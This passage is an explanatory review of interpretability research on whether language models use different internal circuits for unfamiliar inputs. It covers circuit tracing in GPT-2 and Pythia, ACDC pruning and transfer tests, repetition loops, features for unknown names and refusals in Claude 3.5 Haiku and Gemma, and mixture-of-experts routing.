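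Self-repair may also occur without ablation. If an unfamiliar sentence weakened the name movers' signals, the backup heads might respond as they do when an experimenter removes the name movers. The change in signal strength would then change which heads contribute to the answer. Researchers could check this by measuring the backup heads' direct effects on the output for ordinary and unfamiliar sentences, without ablating anything.

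### Two name orders, two families of circuits

All these comparisons treat the ordinary sentences as if the model processed them in one way. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested this by tracing a separate circuit for every sentence. Their method, ACC++, needs only one run of the model and no patching:

- Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
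- Split the signals reaching those tokens according to which earlier component wrote them and which direction they take in the model's internal space. Each combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
- Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the head's attention to that pair, then remove them in order until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the ones that caused the head to attend there.
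- Repeat this for the heads that wrote those signals, and continue back towards the input.

The sentences used 15 wordings and two name orders. The correct name comes second in one order ("John and Mary ... John gave") and first in the other ("Mary and John ... John gave"). Franco and colleagues measured the distance between two circuits as 1 minus the fraction of their combined signals that appear in both. For example, if two circuits have 150 signals each and share 100, they have 200 different signals in total, so the distance is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5.

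In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording made no obvious difference within them. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two circuits, because circuits for the same name order serve as a baseline. Any two circuits will nearly always differ at such a fine level of detail, but random variation would not sort them by name order.

The two groups used many of the same signals. The clearest exception was head 9.9, one of the three name movers, which received very different signals in the two orders. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe what the signals represent. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and an S-inhibition head sent a matching signal to the end of the sentence. Head 9.9 then attended to the name whose mark matched. When the right name came first,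 that mark could not identify it, and head 9.9 depended on more general signals about parallel or repeated structures.

Head 9.9 is a candidate for a role change, since the model uses it for both orders but controls it differently in each. However, its function seems to stay the same, because in both cases it copies the name it attends to. The heads that send it signals may be better candidates, because their contributions differ in kind. If each signal counts as a separate edge, as it does in these circuits, the same finding is a route change.

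A change in what a head attends to is not enough to establish that its role has changed. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a much smaller model, with one layer and two heads, that performs the same task. The second head attends to different names depending on their order in the sentence, but its output corresponds most closely to the difference between the right name and the wrong one. This suggests that the head does the same job whichever names it attends to.

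The descriptions of the signals are the least certain part of Franco and colleagues' results. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed a test of whether their description fitted real examples better than random ones, and they call the descriptions suggestive. The grouping by name order does not depend on these descriptions, so it would hold even if "second item in a pair" were the wrong label. But the method traces the causes of attention, not of the final answer, and it does not follow signals back through the MLP blocks. To confirm that the difference matters, researchers could remove the "second item" signal from sentences with each order and check that the model does worse on only one of the two orders.

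Franco and colleagues also traced circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the sentences in a multilingual model called mGPT. The circuits again grouped first by name order, then by language within each order. They also showed a similar mixture of shared components and different signals: the model reused components across languages, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. Recording only which heads were active would not have revealed these differences.

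Name order matters more in some models than in others. In Pythia-160M, a language model similar in size to GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into many smaller groups based on the sentence's wording, such as whether it began with "While" or "Then". A rewording that barely changes GPT-2 small's circuit may therefore change Pythia's, so evidence that one model reuses its circuit is a poor guide to whether another will do so on the same sentences.

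## Copying rare and common words in the Pythia models

The two name orders in the last example change what a model has to keep track of, so it is not surprising that the circuits differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task and prompt layout fixed and varied only how common the words were. The circuits extracted for rare and common words looked different, but most of the further tests suggested that the model did the same computation for both. The paper calls this mismatch "phantom specialization".

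This shift stays within the training data. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a text collection of about 300 billion tokens. Even the rarest words in the main experiment occur more than once per million tokens, or almost 400,000 times in total. The experiment can therefore show whether a network uses a different mechanism for less familiar words, but not how it handles words that hardly ever appeared in training. The prompts are random strings of words, so they are unlike ordinary text, but this is equally true of the prompts with rare words and those with common words.

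### The task and the 75 circuits

Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In a shortened version, it should complete "river paint seven cloud often river paint" with "seven". Previous-token heads and induction heads do this kind of copying, and they also help GPT-2 small detect repeated names.

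In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band. A typical word in the lowest band occurs about 2.4 times per million tokens, and one in the highest band about 100 times. Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so Bayat Makou and colleagues used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths, which left 703 words per band. A fifth, control condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

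They tested five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights). For each model in each of five conditions, they drew three separate sets of words and extracted a circuit from each set, giving 75 circuits in total.

The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every frequency band, so rare words were nearly as easy for them to copy as common ones. The 70M model did so only 30.1% of the time in the lowest band and 67.0% in the highest, which makes its circuits harder to interpret.

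### How ACDC prunes a network

The circuits came from ACDC, an automatic pruning method introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt and on a corrupted one. Here, the corrupted prompt had random words in place of the repeated five, so there was nothing to copy.
2. Starting near the output and working backwards, choose an edge and replace its signal with the one from the corrupted run.
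3. Measure how far this moves the next-word probabilities away from the full model's, using KL divergence.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it. Then go on to the next edge.

The threshold applies to the increase in divergence caused by each edge removal, as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) states. Bayat Makou and colleagues' formula instead compares the threshold with the total divergence, but that rule could not have produced their circuits. In the 1.4B model, the selected circuit's total divergence was 0.499, far above the threshold of 0.00063. ACDC had removed about 78,500 of the model's 80,581 edges, so each removal added only about 0.000006 on average.

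ACDC is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a removal. Suppose that edges E and F carry the same information, either one is enough, and the threshold is 0.001. With rare words, removing E raises the divergence by 0.0009, so ACDC drops E. Removing F would now destroy the signal, so F stays. With common words, removing E raises the divergence by 0.0011, so E stays and ACDC drops F instead. The two circuits contain different edges even though the full model uses both edges for both kinds of word.

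The threshold influences which edges survive, so using a different one for each band could have created differences between the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore chose one threshold per model, using the control condition, and applied it to all five conditions. The resulting circuits were clearly relevant to the task, since removing a circuit and keeping the rest of the model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to 0.44% in the other six.

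### Evidence that looks like a route change

Overlap here is the fraction of two circuits' combined edges that appear in both. In the table, "rarer" means the two lower bands and "commoner" means the two higher ones.

| Model | Average edges per circuit | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy of rarer-word circuits on commoner words | Accuracy of commoner-word circuits on rarer words |
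|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 409 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| 160M | 1,407 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| 410M | 3,581 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 1B | 915 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| 1.4B | 2,277 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

(The 1B model has fewer layers and attention heads than the 410M model, and so fewer edges.)

In the 1.4B model, a circuit extracted for rare words and one extracted for common words overlap by about 0.37, while two circuits for the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385. If both circuits are of average size, they share about 1,220 edges between bands and 1,266 within a band. Nearly all of the difference between the rare-word and common-word circuits therefore also appears when word frequency doesn't change. An analyst who extracted only one circuit per band might well mistake this difference for a route change.

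The small remaining gap is probably real, because its 95% confidence interval excludes zero in all five models. Word frequency seems to affect which edges ACDC keeps. The comparison of circuits for repeated names lacked a baseline like the within-band overlap.

In the models above 70M, the circuits for rarer words also tended to be larger. In the 1.4B model, ACDC kept an average of 2,567 edges for the lowest frequency band and 2,024 for the highest. Rare words therefore seem to need more of the network, although the size differences were not statistically significant in any model after correction for multiple tests.

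The transfer tests support the same conclusion. In every model, circuits from rarer words did better on more common words than circuits from more common words did on rarer ones. The gap ranged from 4.7 percentage points in the 410M model to 20.4 in the 1.4B model. Part of it arises because rarer words are harder for any circuit. In the 1.4B model, the rarer words' own circuits averaged 82.9% on those words, and the more common words' own circuits averaged 90.7% on theirs. Circuits from rarer words did no worse than this on more common words (92.1%), but circuits from more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones, about 11 points below the rarer words' own circuits.

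A shortfall of 11 points is not negligible. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. This is plausible, but comparing circuits of equal size would test it better. They also lowered the threshold for the 1.4B model, which enlarged its control circuit from 2,097 to 3,770 edges. The circuit's average accuracy on the four bands, relative to its accuracy on the control prompts, fell slightly from 0.935 to 0.913, so extra edges alone may not be enough to raise it.

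### Transfer efficiency

If the edges that differ between bands do work that only one band needs, they should help that band much more than the others. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the universal core, the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. They then added a band's specific edges and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions:

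transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A transfer efficiency near 1 means the edges help every condition about equally, and a value near 0 means they help only their own condition. In the 1.4B model, the gain was 0.756 on the edges' own condition and 0.733 on the others, so transfer efficiency was 0.733/0.756 = 97%. It was 81.4% in the 70M model, 92.6% in the 160M, 96.4% in the 410M and 94.4% in the 1B. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.028.

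The test seems to have added every edge of the circuit outside the core, although its description implies that it added only the edges unique to one band. In all five models, the reported gain matches the full circuit's accuracy minus the core's, to within rounding. For example, the 1.4B model's full circuits scored 0.879 and its core 0.124, a difference of 0.755. Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges unique to one band contribute negligible accuracy, so these edges are unlikely to have closed the whole gap alone.

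If so, the 97% is still evidence that whole circuits transfer well on average, after subtracting what the core does by itself. It is weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band. It also averages over conditions, so good transfer from rarer to more common words can offset poorer transfer in the other direction.

In every model, circuits kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on the condition they came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that the way ACDC replaces signals causes this advantage, because it practically disappeared when they replaced the signals with zeros. But using zeros left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare. For example, the added edges raised the 1.4B model's accuracy by only 0.004 on their own condition and 0.003 on the others. The 160M model is more informative, with a gain of 0.127 on both.

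When signals were replaced with averages, the gain in the 1.4B model was 0.141 on the edges' own condition and 0.093 on the others, a transfer efficiency of only 66%. The advantage on the edges' own condition was not statistically significant in any model, but in the three biggest models it was larger than under the previous intervention, so a weak form of specialization remains possible.

### A core that most conditions share

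The universal core performed worse as the models grew, retaining 71.4% of the full circuits' accuracy in the 70M model but only 13.7% in the 1.4B model. Bayat Makou and colleagues then relaxed the rule and kept the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70M, this larger core recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuits. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose from 0.124 to at least 0.87. The universal core's decline is therefore not enough to show that larger models process the bands more separately.

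A universal core can thus fail because it lacks a few edges that ACDC happened to drop in one condition. If five conditions each drop a different necessary edge, perhaps because a substitute was available, the universal core will contain none of those five edges, while the core shared by most conditions will contain all of them.

This result is strong evidence against any single band depending on edges of its own. It is weaker evidence against a broad division between rarer and more common words, because an edge could qualify for the core by appearing in the low, medium and high bands and still do nothing for the most common words. The core's accuracy on each band does not show which core edges that band needs.

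The universal core is consistent with a single copying mechanism. Previous-token heads were over-represented in it in all five models, and heads with the standard induction pattern were over-represented in every model above 70M. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with that pattern were in the core. The edges unique to one band came disproportionately from heads with diffuse attention and from heads that attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

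### The same words, extracted again

Repeating the extraction tests whether an edge belongs to a frequency band or only to one run of the method. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet the circuits performed alike when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested them on prompts from other draws of the same band. For each model, a circuit's accuracy on the new prompts averaged between 0.990 and 1.017 times its accuracy on the original draw.

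Edges unique to one condition were the least reproducible. Between 87% and 93% of them appeared in only one of the three draws, and about 1% appeared in all three, compared with 57% to 82% of the universal edges. An edge that ACDC rarely selects is likely to turn up in only one condition by chance, so an edge found only for rare words in a single extraction probably has little to do with rare words.

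The edges were much more repeatable in the 70M model, where 68% to 73% recurred in all three draws. Larger models may contain more interchangeable paths, but memory limits also meant that ACDC used only 64 prompts per circuit in the 1.4B model, compared with 256 in the 70M model. Fewer prompts would make the selection noisier even if the two models were equally redundant.

A second method, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients (measures of how the output responds to small changes in a signal), supports the view that many of these edges were borderline. It ranked 59% to 84% of the edges unique to one condition too low to belong in a circuit the size of ACDC's, compared with 20% to 32% of the universal edges. These low-ranked edges are the most likely to be kept or dropped because of tiny differences between prompts, like E and F in the earlier example.

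Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the instability. The full model may contain several independent paths for copying a word, a redundancy like the one behind self-repair. Or it may have one main mechanism that many different sparse circuits can approximate, much as 85 circuits reproduced one XOR network. Ablating several of the circuits together in the full model would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers have not done this.

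### Swapping internal states between rare and common words

The tests so far depend on extracted circuits, whereas interchange interventions use the full model. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the model on a source prompt from one band and stored the residual stream at the last token. They then copied it into a run on a prompt from another band and checked whether the model gave the source prompt's answer.

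In every model above 70M, the answer followed the source at least 94% of the time for each of the 20 ordered pairs of different bands. The success rates of swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the internal representations of rare and common words are interchangeable.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the reported figures come from the layer where the swap worked best. In the 70M, 160M and 410M models, that was the last layer. There, the residual stream at the last token contains everything that determines the output, so swapping it in has to reproduce the source prompt's answer, however the model computed it. In the 1B and 1.4B models, two more layers followed the swap. This shows that those two layers can use a state from either band, but the models had mostly finished copying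 the word by then.

The late swap would work perfectly even if the model used heads A and B to find a rare word and heads C and D to find a common one, as long as both pairs wrote the answer into the residual stream in the same form. Swapping the output of a particular previous-token or induction head between bands would test more directly whether the intermediate steps are the same.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did find one effect of word frequency when they looked at earlier layers. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into next-word probabilities as if the model ended there. In all five models, predictions settled at later layers for rare words than for common ones. In the 1.4B model, the lowest and highest frequency bands differed by about 7 of the 24 layers. This difference shrank somewhat but remained when they used a version of the lens trained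 to correct for differences between layers.

This delay could be a change in strength, if the usual heads send weaker signals that take more layers to add up to a clear answer. It could also be partly a change of route, if later components contribute more for rare words. Late MLP blocks did contribute slightly more for these words, but the cause of the delay is unknown.

### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

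A circuit's score also depends on which signals the researcher restores when running it alone. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry their normal signals. In source-level evaluation, any component with at least one selected edge sends its normal signal along all its edges, including those ACDC removed.

Suppose an attention head sends its output to ten later components and ACDC keeps one of these connections. Edge-level evaluation restores only that connection, while source-level evaluation restores all ten. If this happens with several heads, source-level evaluation can run a nominally very sparse circuit with most of the network's connections intact.

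The universal core's accuracy was much higher at the source level (between 0.51 and 0.99) than at the edge level (between 0.12 and 0.62). The difference ranged from 0.22 in the 70M model to 0.85 in the 1.4B model. The 1.4B model's core therefore appeared almost complete at the source level, although its selected edges alone gave the right answer only 12% of the time.

These figures describe a deliberately incomplete circuit. The 1.4B model's full circuits already scored 0.879 at the edge level, so source-level evaluation could have raised their accuracy by at most 0.12. The choice between the two methods still matters for transfer tests. If a circuit lacks the edges that an unfamiliar input needs but contains the components those edges start from, source-level evaluation will restore the edges and the circuit will appear to transfer. An analyst could then miss a real change in which edges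 the model uses.

### Small networks that do use two routes

Tests that find no specialization are informative only if they can detect it when it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a task with two different ways of finding the answer. A single cue token at the start of each prompt determined which rule applied:

- Under the first cue, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of the query token and copy the token that followed it, much as in the Pythia task.
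- Under the second cue, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and recall the query's partner from a fixed table memorised during training.

Two prompts that differed only in the cue could have different answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten four-layer transformers, with four attention heads per layer, on an even mixture of the two cues, varying only the random seed. Seven learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy on new prompts.

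Before extracting any circuits, they checked whether each network used separate components for the two rules. If it did, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers would impair copying but not recall, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers would impair recall but not copying. Six of the seven networks passed, and the main test included only those six.

They then applied the same pruning method, threshold rule and transfer tests as before. The table compares the averages for these six networks with those for two of the Pythia models.

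| Comparison | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and recall, small networks | 0.789 | 0.211 | −0.056 |
| Frequency bands, Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.814 |
| Frequency bands, Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.970 |

The tests detected two mechanisms in all six networks. A circuit for one rule scored 0.999 on its own rule but only 0.577 on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would score 0.5. The transfer efficiency was negative, which means that edges specific to one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other. Two circuits of these sizes with randomly chosen edges would overlap by 0.141, so the observed overlap of 0.211 was not much above chance.

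In the small networks, one token determines whether the answer depends mainly on attention heads or on MLP blocks, which is a clear example of a route change. The overlaps between circuits would have been enough on their own to reveal this change, because circuits for the same rule were much more alike than circuits for different rules. In the 1.4B Pythia model, by contrast, circuits for the same band were almost as different from one another as circuits for different bands.

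The control shows that the tests do not always produce high transfer. But it is an extreme case, with two unrelated computations in networks chosen because their routes were separate. It does not show whether the tests would detect a tenth of a pretrained model's copying shifting to other heads when the words are rare. Networks trained to mix the two routes in known proportions could establish how small a change the method can detect.

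Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried a milder change in the 160M model, removing the ten words between the target and the repeated sequence. They report a transfer efficiency of 96.7%, here calculated by dividing a circuit's accuracy on the other version of the task by its accuracy on its own version. This overstates the transfer in one direction. The circuit for the shorter prompts did almost as well on the standard prompts (80.4%) as on its own (82.7%), but the standard prompts' own circuit scored 92.4% there, 12 points higher.

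### The same comparison with grammar

Copying random words is an unusual task, so Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison with subject–verb agreement. The model received a phrase such as "The curtains near the scaffold" and had to assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", despite the singular noun just before the verb. The nouns varied in frequency, while the verbs stayed the same. Only three frequency bands had enough suitable nouns to match noun lengths exactly, with 117 singular–plural pairs in each.

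Transfer efficiency across these bands was between 94% and 99% in the five models. A core of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed about as well as the full circuits, with average accuracy between 0.996 and 1.038 times theirs. Circuits had a statistically significant advantage on the band they came from only in the 410M model, where it was 1.9 percentage points.

There was less apparent specialization to explain. In the 1.4B model, the overlap was 0.54 between bands and 0.59 within them, but in the 410M model it was 0.69 between bands and 0.63 within them. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and the transfer asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The larger circuits for rarer words and the original direction of the asymmetry therefore seem specific to the copying task, which fits the suggestion that circuit size caused the asymmetry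 there.

The replication supports the finding that circuits with different edges can perform similarly, but Bayat Makou and colleagues did not repeat the interchange interventions, the gradient-based comparison or the source-level evaluation on this task.

### Changes the tests could miss

For the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own condition if that advantage was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They could easily have missed smaller effects. The estimate treats each model's 15 comparisons as independent, but many share circuits, so the advantage needed for an 80% chance of detection may be somewhat larger.

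ACDC also kept or removed each edge for the whole prompt rather than at each token position. If a model used an edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words, both circuits would contain the same edge and transfer perfectly. The researchers looked for such differences by estimating how much each shared edge mattered at each of the five repeated words. The similarity of these patterns was 0.978 to 0.990 between bands and 0.981 to 0.995 within them, where 1 means identical. The difference was statistically significant in every model but very small. The researchers did not extract separate circuits for each position, which would show whether position affects the answer.

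They also did not look at features, the separate pieces of information that a single component's signal can carry. If rare and common words produced different signals along the same edges, as the two name orders did for one of GPT-2 small's name movers, the list of edges would not change. A transfer test would also miss the difference, because each retained edge carries whatever signal the model produces on the new prompt. Tracing the individual signals that reach the induction heads for words of different frequencies would show whether the heads find the word to copy in the same way regardless of frequency.

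## Repeated text, unknown names and expert layers: networks that appear to switch

Word frequency changed which edges ACDC selected in the Pythia models, but there was little evidence of a second copying mechanism. Three other cases look more like real route changes. More than one mechanism may cause language models to get stuck repeating text. Language models also seem to have a separate pathway for declining questions about unfamiliar people. Some models contain a router that selects different parts of the network for different tokens, so researchers can observe the route directly.

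### Two ways to get stuck in a loop

Language models sometimes fall into a loop and keep repeating the same passage. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether loops that look alike can come from different internal processes. In their natural condition, the prompt was ordinary text from the Pile, and the model began to loop on its own. In their in-context condition, the prompt explicitly called for copying. The loops had a similar form in both conditions, but the repeated text could differ.

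Their main model was Pythia-1.4B, which looped after 82.5% of the ordinary texts and after every copying prompt. They measured how confident the model was in each token and how strongly each attention head promoted or suppressed the repetition.

| Measurement | Natural loops | In-context loops |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the next token | High from the first few repetitions | Low at first, with a marked rise around the second repetition |
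| Attention heads | Many heads across the network, active early | A few heads, with others increasingly pushing against repetition |

They also tried to disturb the loops with top-p sampling. Instead of always taking the likeliest token, the model picks at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. When the prompt already contained several repetitions, the in-context loops kept nearly the same wording even at a high p, while the wording of the natural loops varied more. (The paper's discussion describes this differently, and has sampling change the repeated tokens in the in-context condition.)

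The evidence about heads is only descriptive. Mahaut and Franzon did not ablate any heads in the paper's first version, so it doesn't show whether the in-context loops depend on the few heads active in them, or whether the natural loops could occur without those heads. There is also no baseline for how much head activity differs between two natural loops.

Sampling intervenes on the text the model writes, not on a route inside the model. Its effect also depends heavily on the model's confidence. Suppose a loop has 25 tokens and p is 0.95. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, sampling always selects the correct token, and the loop repeats exactly. If the model gives each correct token 90% and the next candidate 5%, sampling selects the correct token about 94.7% of the time, and the whole loop repeats exactly only 26% of the time. A modest difference in the strength of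 one mechanism could therefore make one loop much more stable than another.

Two further results suggest that any division between the mechanisms is incomplete. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, relied on the same two heads in both conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the conditions became more alike as the loops went on. Mahaut and Franzon think this may mean that the model comes to rely on the most recent text even in the natural condition. If so, one mechanism could start a loop and another could continue it.

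Ablation could settle much of this. If removing the few heads stopped the in-context loops but not the natural ones, that would be strong evidence for a route change, especially if removing a different set had the opposite effect. Similar ablations confirmed the separate routes in the small networks that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports a different kind of causal experiment, in which the training was changed. A model trained without any reward for copying was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing repeated random tokens, and a second version was 89% less accurate. Its ability to continue repeated passages of Wikipedia text also declined during training. But those passages were already repeated in the prompt, so they are closer to the in-context condition than to spontaneous loops. A better test for this question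 would be to give such a model ordinary text and see whether it still loops.

### How an unknown name leads to a refusal

The name of an obscure person is a common example of an out-of-distribution input. A model can say that it doesn't know the person, or it can hallucinate (make up an answer). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

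They trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's MLP neurons with 30 million features, few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose edges are the features' effects on one another. The graph describes the replacement model, so they treated it as a hypothesis about Haiku and tested it by changing the strength of the features in Haiku.

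One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku apologised that it had no record of him. The graph suggests the following steps:

1. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport.
2. Features that are active for almost any question put to the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features.
3. The name "Michael Batkin" activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
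4. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so the apology outweighs the name of a sport.

With Michael Jordan, the first two steps were similar, but features related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, which were inactive or weaker than with Batkin, and Haiku answered "Basketball". Refusing therefore seems to be the default in a conversation, and a familiar name overrides it. Outside the conversation format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

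Lindsey and colleagues tested the pathway with several interventions:

| Question | Change to the features | Effect on Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes answers with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | Does not refuse |
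| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" | Makes up an answer instead of refusing |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" substantially | Eventually refuses instead of making up an answer |

The last case began as a natural mistake, when Haiku credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not name one of his papers. The model erred by using the pathway for familiar names, which should have stayed suppressed.

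This is much better evidence than a list of active features, because changing the features changed the answers in both directions. It still covers only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues report that the changes had to be quite large compared with the features' normal activity, and the "unknown name" features unexpectedly failed to cause a refusal for Jordan. Their technique also holds earlier layers at the chosen values, so some of the internal effects automatically match the graph. They regard the effects on the model's answers as the most important check. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the prompts they present are not a random sample.

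### The same question in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

To look inside the models, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal signal as a sum of a few features, called latents. They scored each latent by how selectively it was active:

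separation score = share of unknown items that activate it − share of known items that activate it

A latent that was active for 80% of unknown items and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. For latents that detect known items, the subtraction is reversed. Ferrando and colleagues took each latent's lowest score across the four types of item and picked the latents for which that score was highest. The "unknown" latent they found this way responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

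They then added the latent's direction to the residual stream, a technique called steering. On 100 questions about unknown items, steering with the "unknown" latent made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Steering with the "known" latent reduced refusals slightly. As a control, they steered with ten random latents at the same strength. The control matters because the added signal was about twice as large as the normal residual stream.

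A second intervention removed the "unknown" direction from the weights instead of adding to it. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), a row of weights (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), so the layer can no longer write anything along that direction. Making this change throughout the network greatly reduced refusals, which shows that they depend on the direction at its ordinary strength. Steering alone could have shown only that an unnaturally large signal can cause refusals.

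Ferrando and colleagues also found that fact-retrieval heads, which carry information from the item's name to the end of the prompt, paid less attention to unknown names than to known ones. Steering with the "unknown" latent reduced this attention even for a known name, and steering with the "known" latent increased it. In Gemma, an unfamiliar name therefore seems to weaken the model's usual mechanism for recalling facts as well as promote a refusal. The attribution graphs could not have explained a similar effect in Haiku, because they hold attention patterns fixed.

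The two studies disagree mainly about the "unknown" features. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" latent made the model refuse a question about a famous player, whereas in Haiku activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to do so. The studies used different models, features and intervention strengths, any of which could explain the disagreement. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

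### When a graded signal flips the answer

Haiku either names a sport or apologises, which makes its response look like a switch. But the signal behind it can vary by degrees. When Lindsey and colleagues gradually increased the "known answer" features on the Batson question, the effect grew stronger. An invented example shows how a graded signal can relate to the route. Suppose that k is the strength of the known-name signal, and that it suppresses a refusal signal r:

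r = ReLU(3 − k)

The signal for answering is always 1, and the model gives whichever response has the stronger signal.

| Known-name signal | Refusal signal | Answering signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Refuses |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Refuses |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Answers |
| 3.5 | 0 | 1 | Answers |

When k rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the response flips, but every signal that was active stays active, so this is purely a strength change by the definition for ReLU networks. The route changes when k rises from 0 to 1.5, because the known-name signal starts to contribute, and again when k rises from 2.5 to 3.5, because the refusal unit's gate closes. The response stays the same both times. Whether the answer changes is therefore poor evidence of whether the route has changed.

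In Haiku, the "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, weakly active for Karpathy and more active for Jordan. At the level of features, going from Batson to Jordan is a route change, while going from Karpathy to Jordan looks mostly like a strength change. An analyst who treated each MLP block as a single component might see only strength changes across all three names.

Some of the thresholds are part of the researchers' tools. The autoencoders that Ferrando and colleagues used set a latent to zero unless its signal exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 2, a signal of 1.9 becomes 0 and one of 2.1 stays 2.1, so the latent appears to switch on when the underlying signal in the network has barely changed. The separation score then depends only on whether a latent is active, not on how active it is, so choosing the latents with the highest scores favours the most switch-like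 ones.

Discarding the items the model knew a little about also sharpens the contrast, because a graded signal should be easiest to see in those items. Researchers could include them and measure the signal before the autoencoder applies its threshold. If the values fell into two groups with few in between, the network itself would probably be switching. If they formed a continuous range, most of the switch would come from the autoencoder or from the final choice of a word.

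Ferrando and colleagues found a different latent by comparing right and wrong answers in the older Gemma 2B chat model, and it provides some evidence of overlap. Its AUC was 0.732 (guessing would give 0.5), so it is a useful signal of uncertainty but far from a clean switch.

Unfamiliar names probably do change which features the network uses, with a graded familiarity signal controlling the change. The interventions are good evidence for the link between familiarity and refusal. They are weaker evidence about how abruptly the change happens under normal conditions, because most of them used unusually strong signals.

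### Models that choose their own components

A mixture-of-experts model makes some of its route explicit. In place of a single MLP block, a layer has several parallel blocks called experts. A router gives each expert a score for each token, and only the k experts with the highest scores run. The layer's output is:

y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here x is the incoming signal, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. A route change occurs when the router chooses a different set of experts, and a strength change occurs when it chooses the same experts but weights them differently.

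Suppose that a layer chooses two of three experts and applies softmax to their scores to get the weights:

| Scores for A, B and C | Experts chosen | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 | A and B | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| 4.0, 1.5, 1.4 | A and B | 0.92 and 0.08 |
| 2.0, 1.4, 1.5 | A and C | 0.62 and 0.38 |

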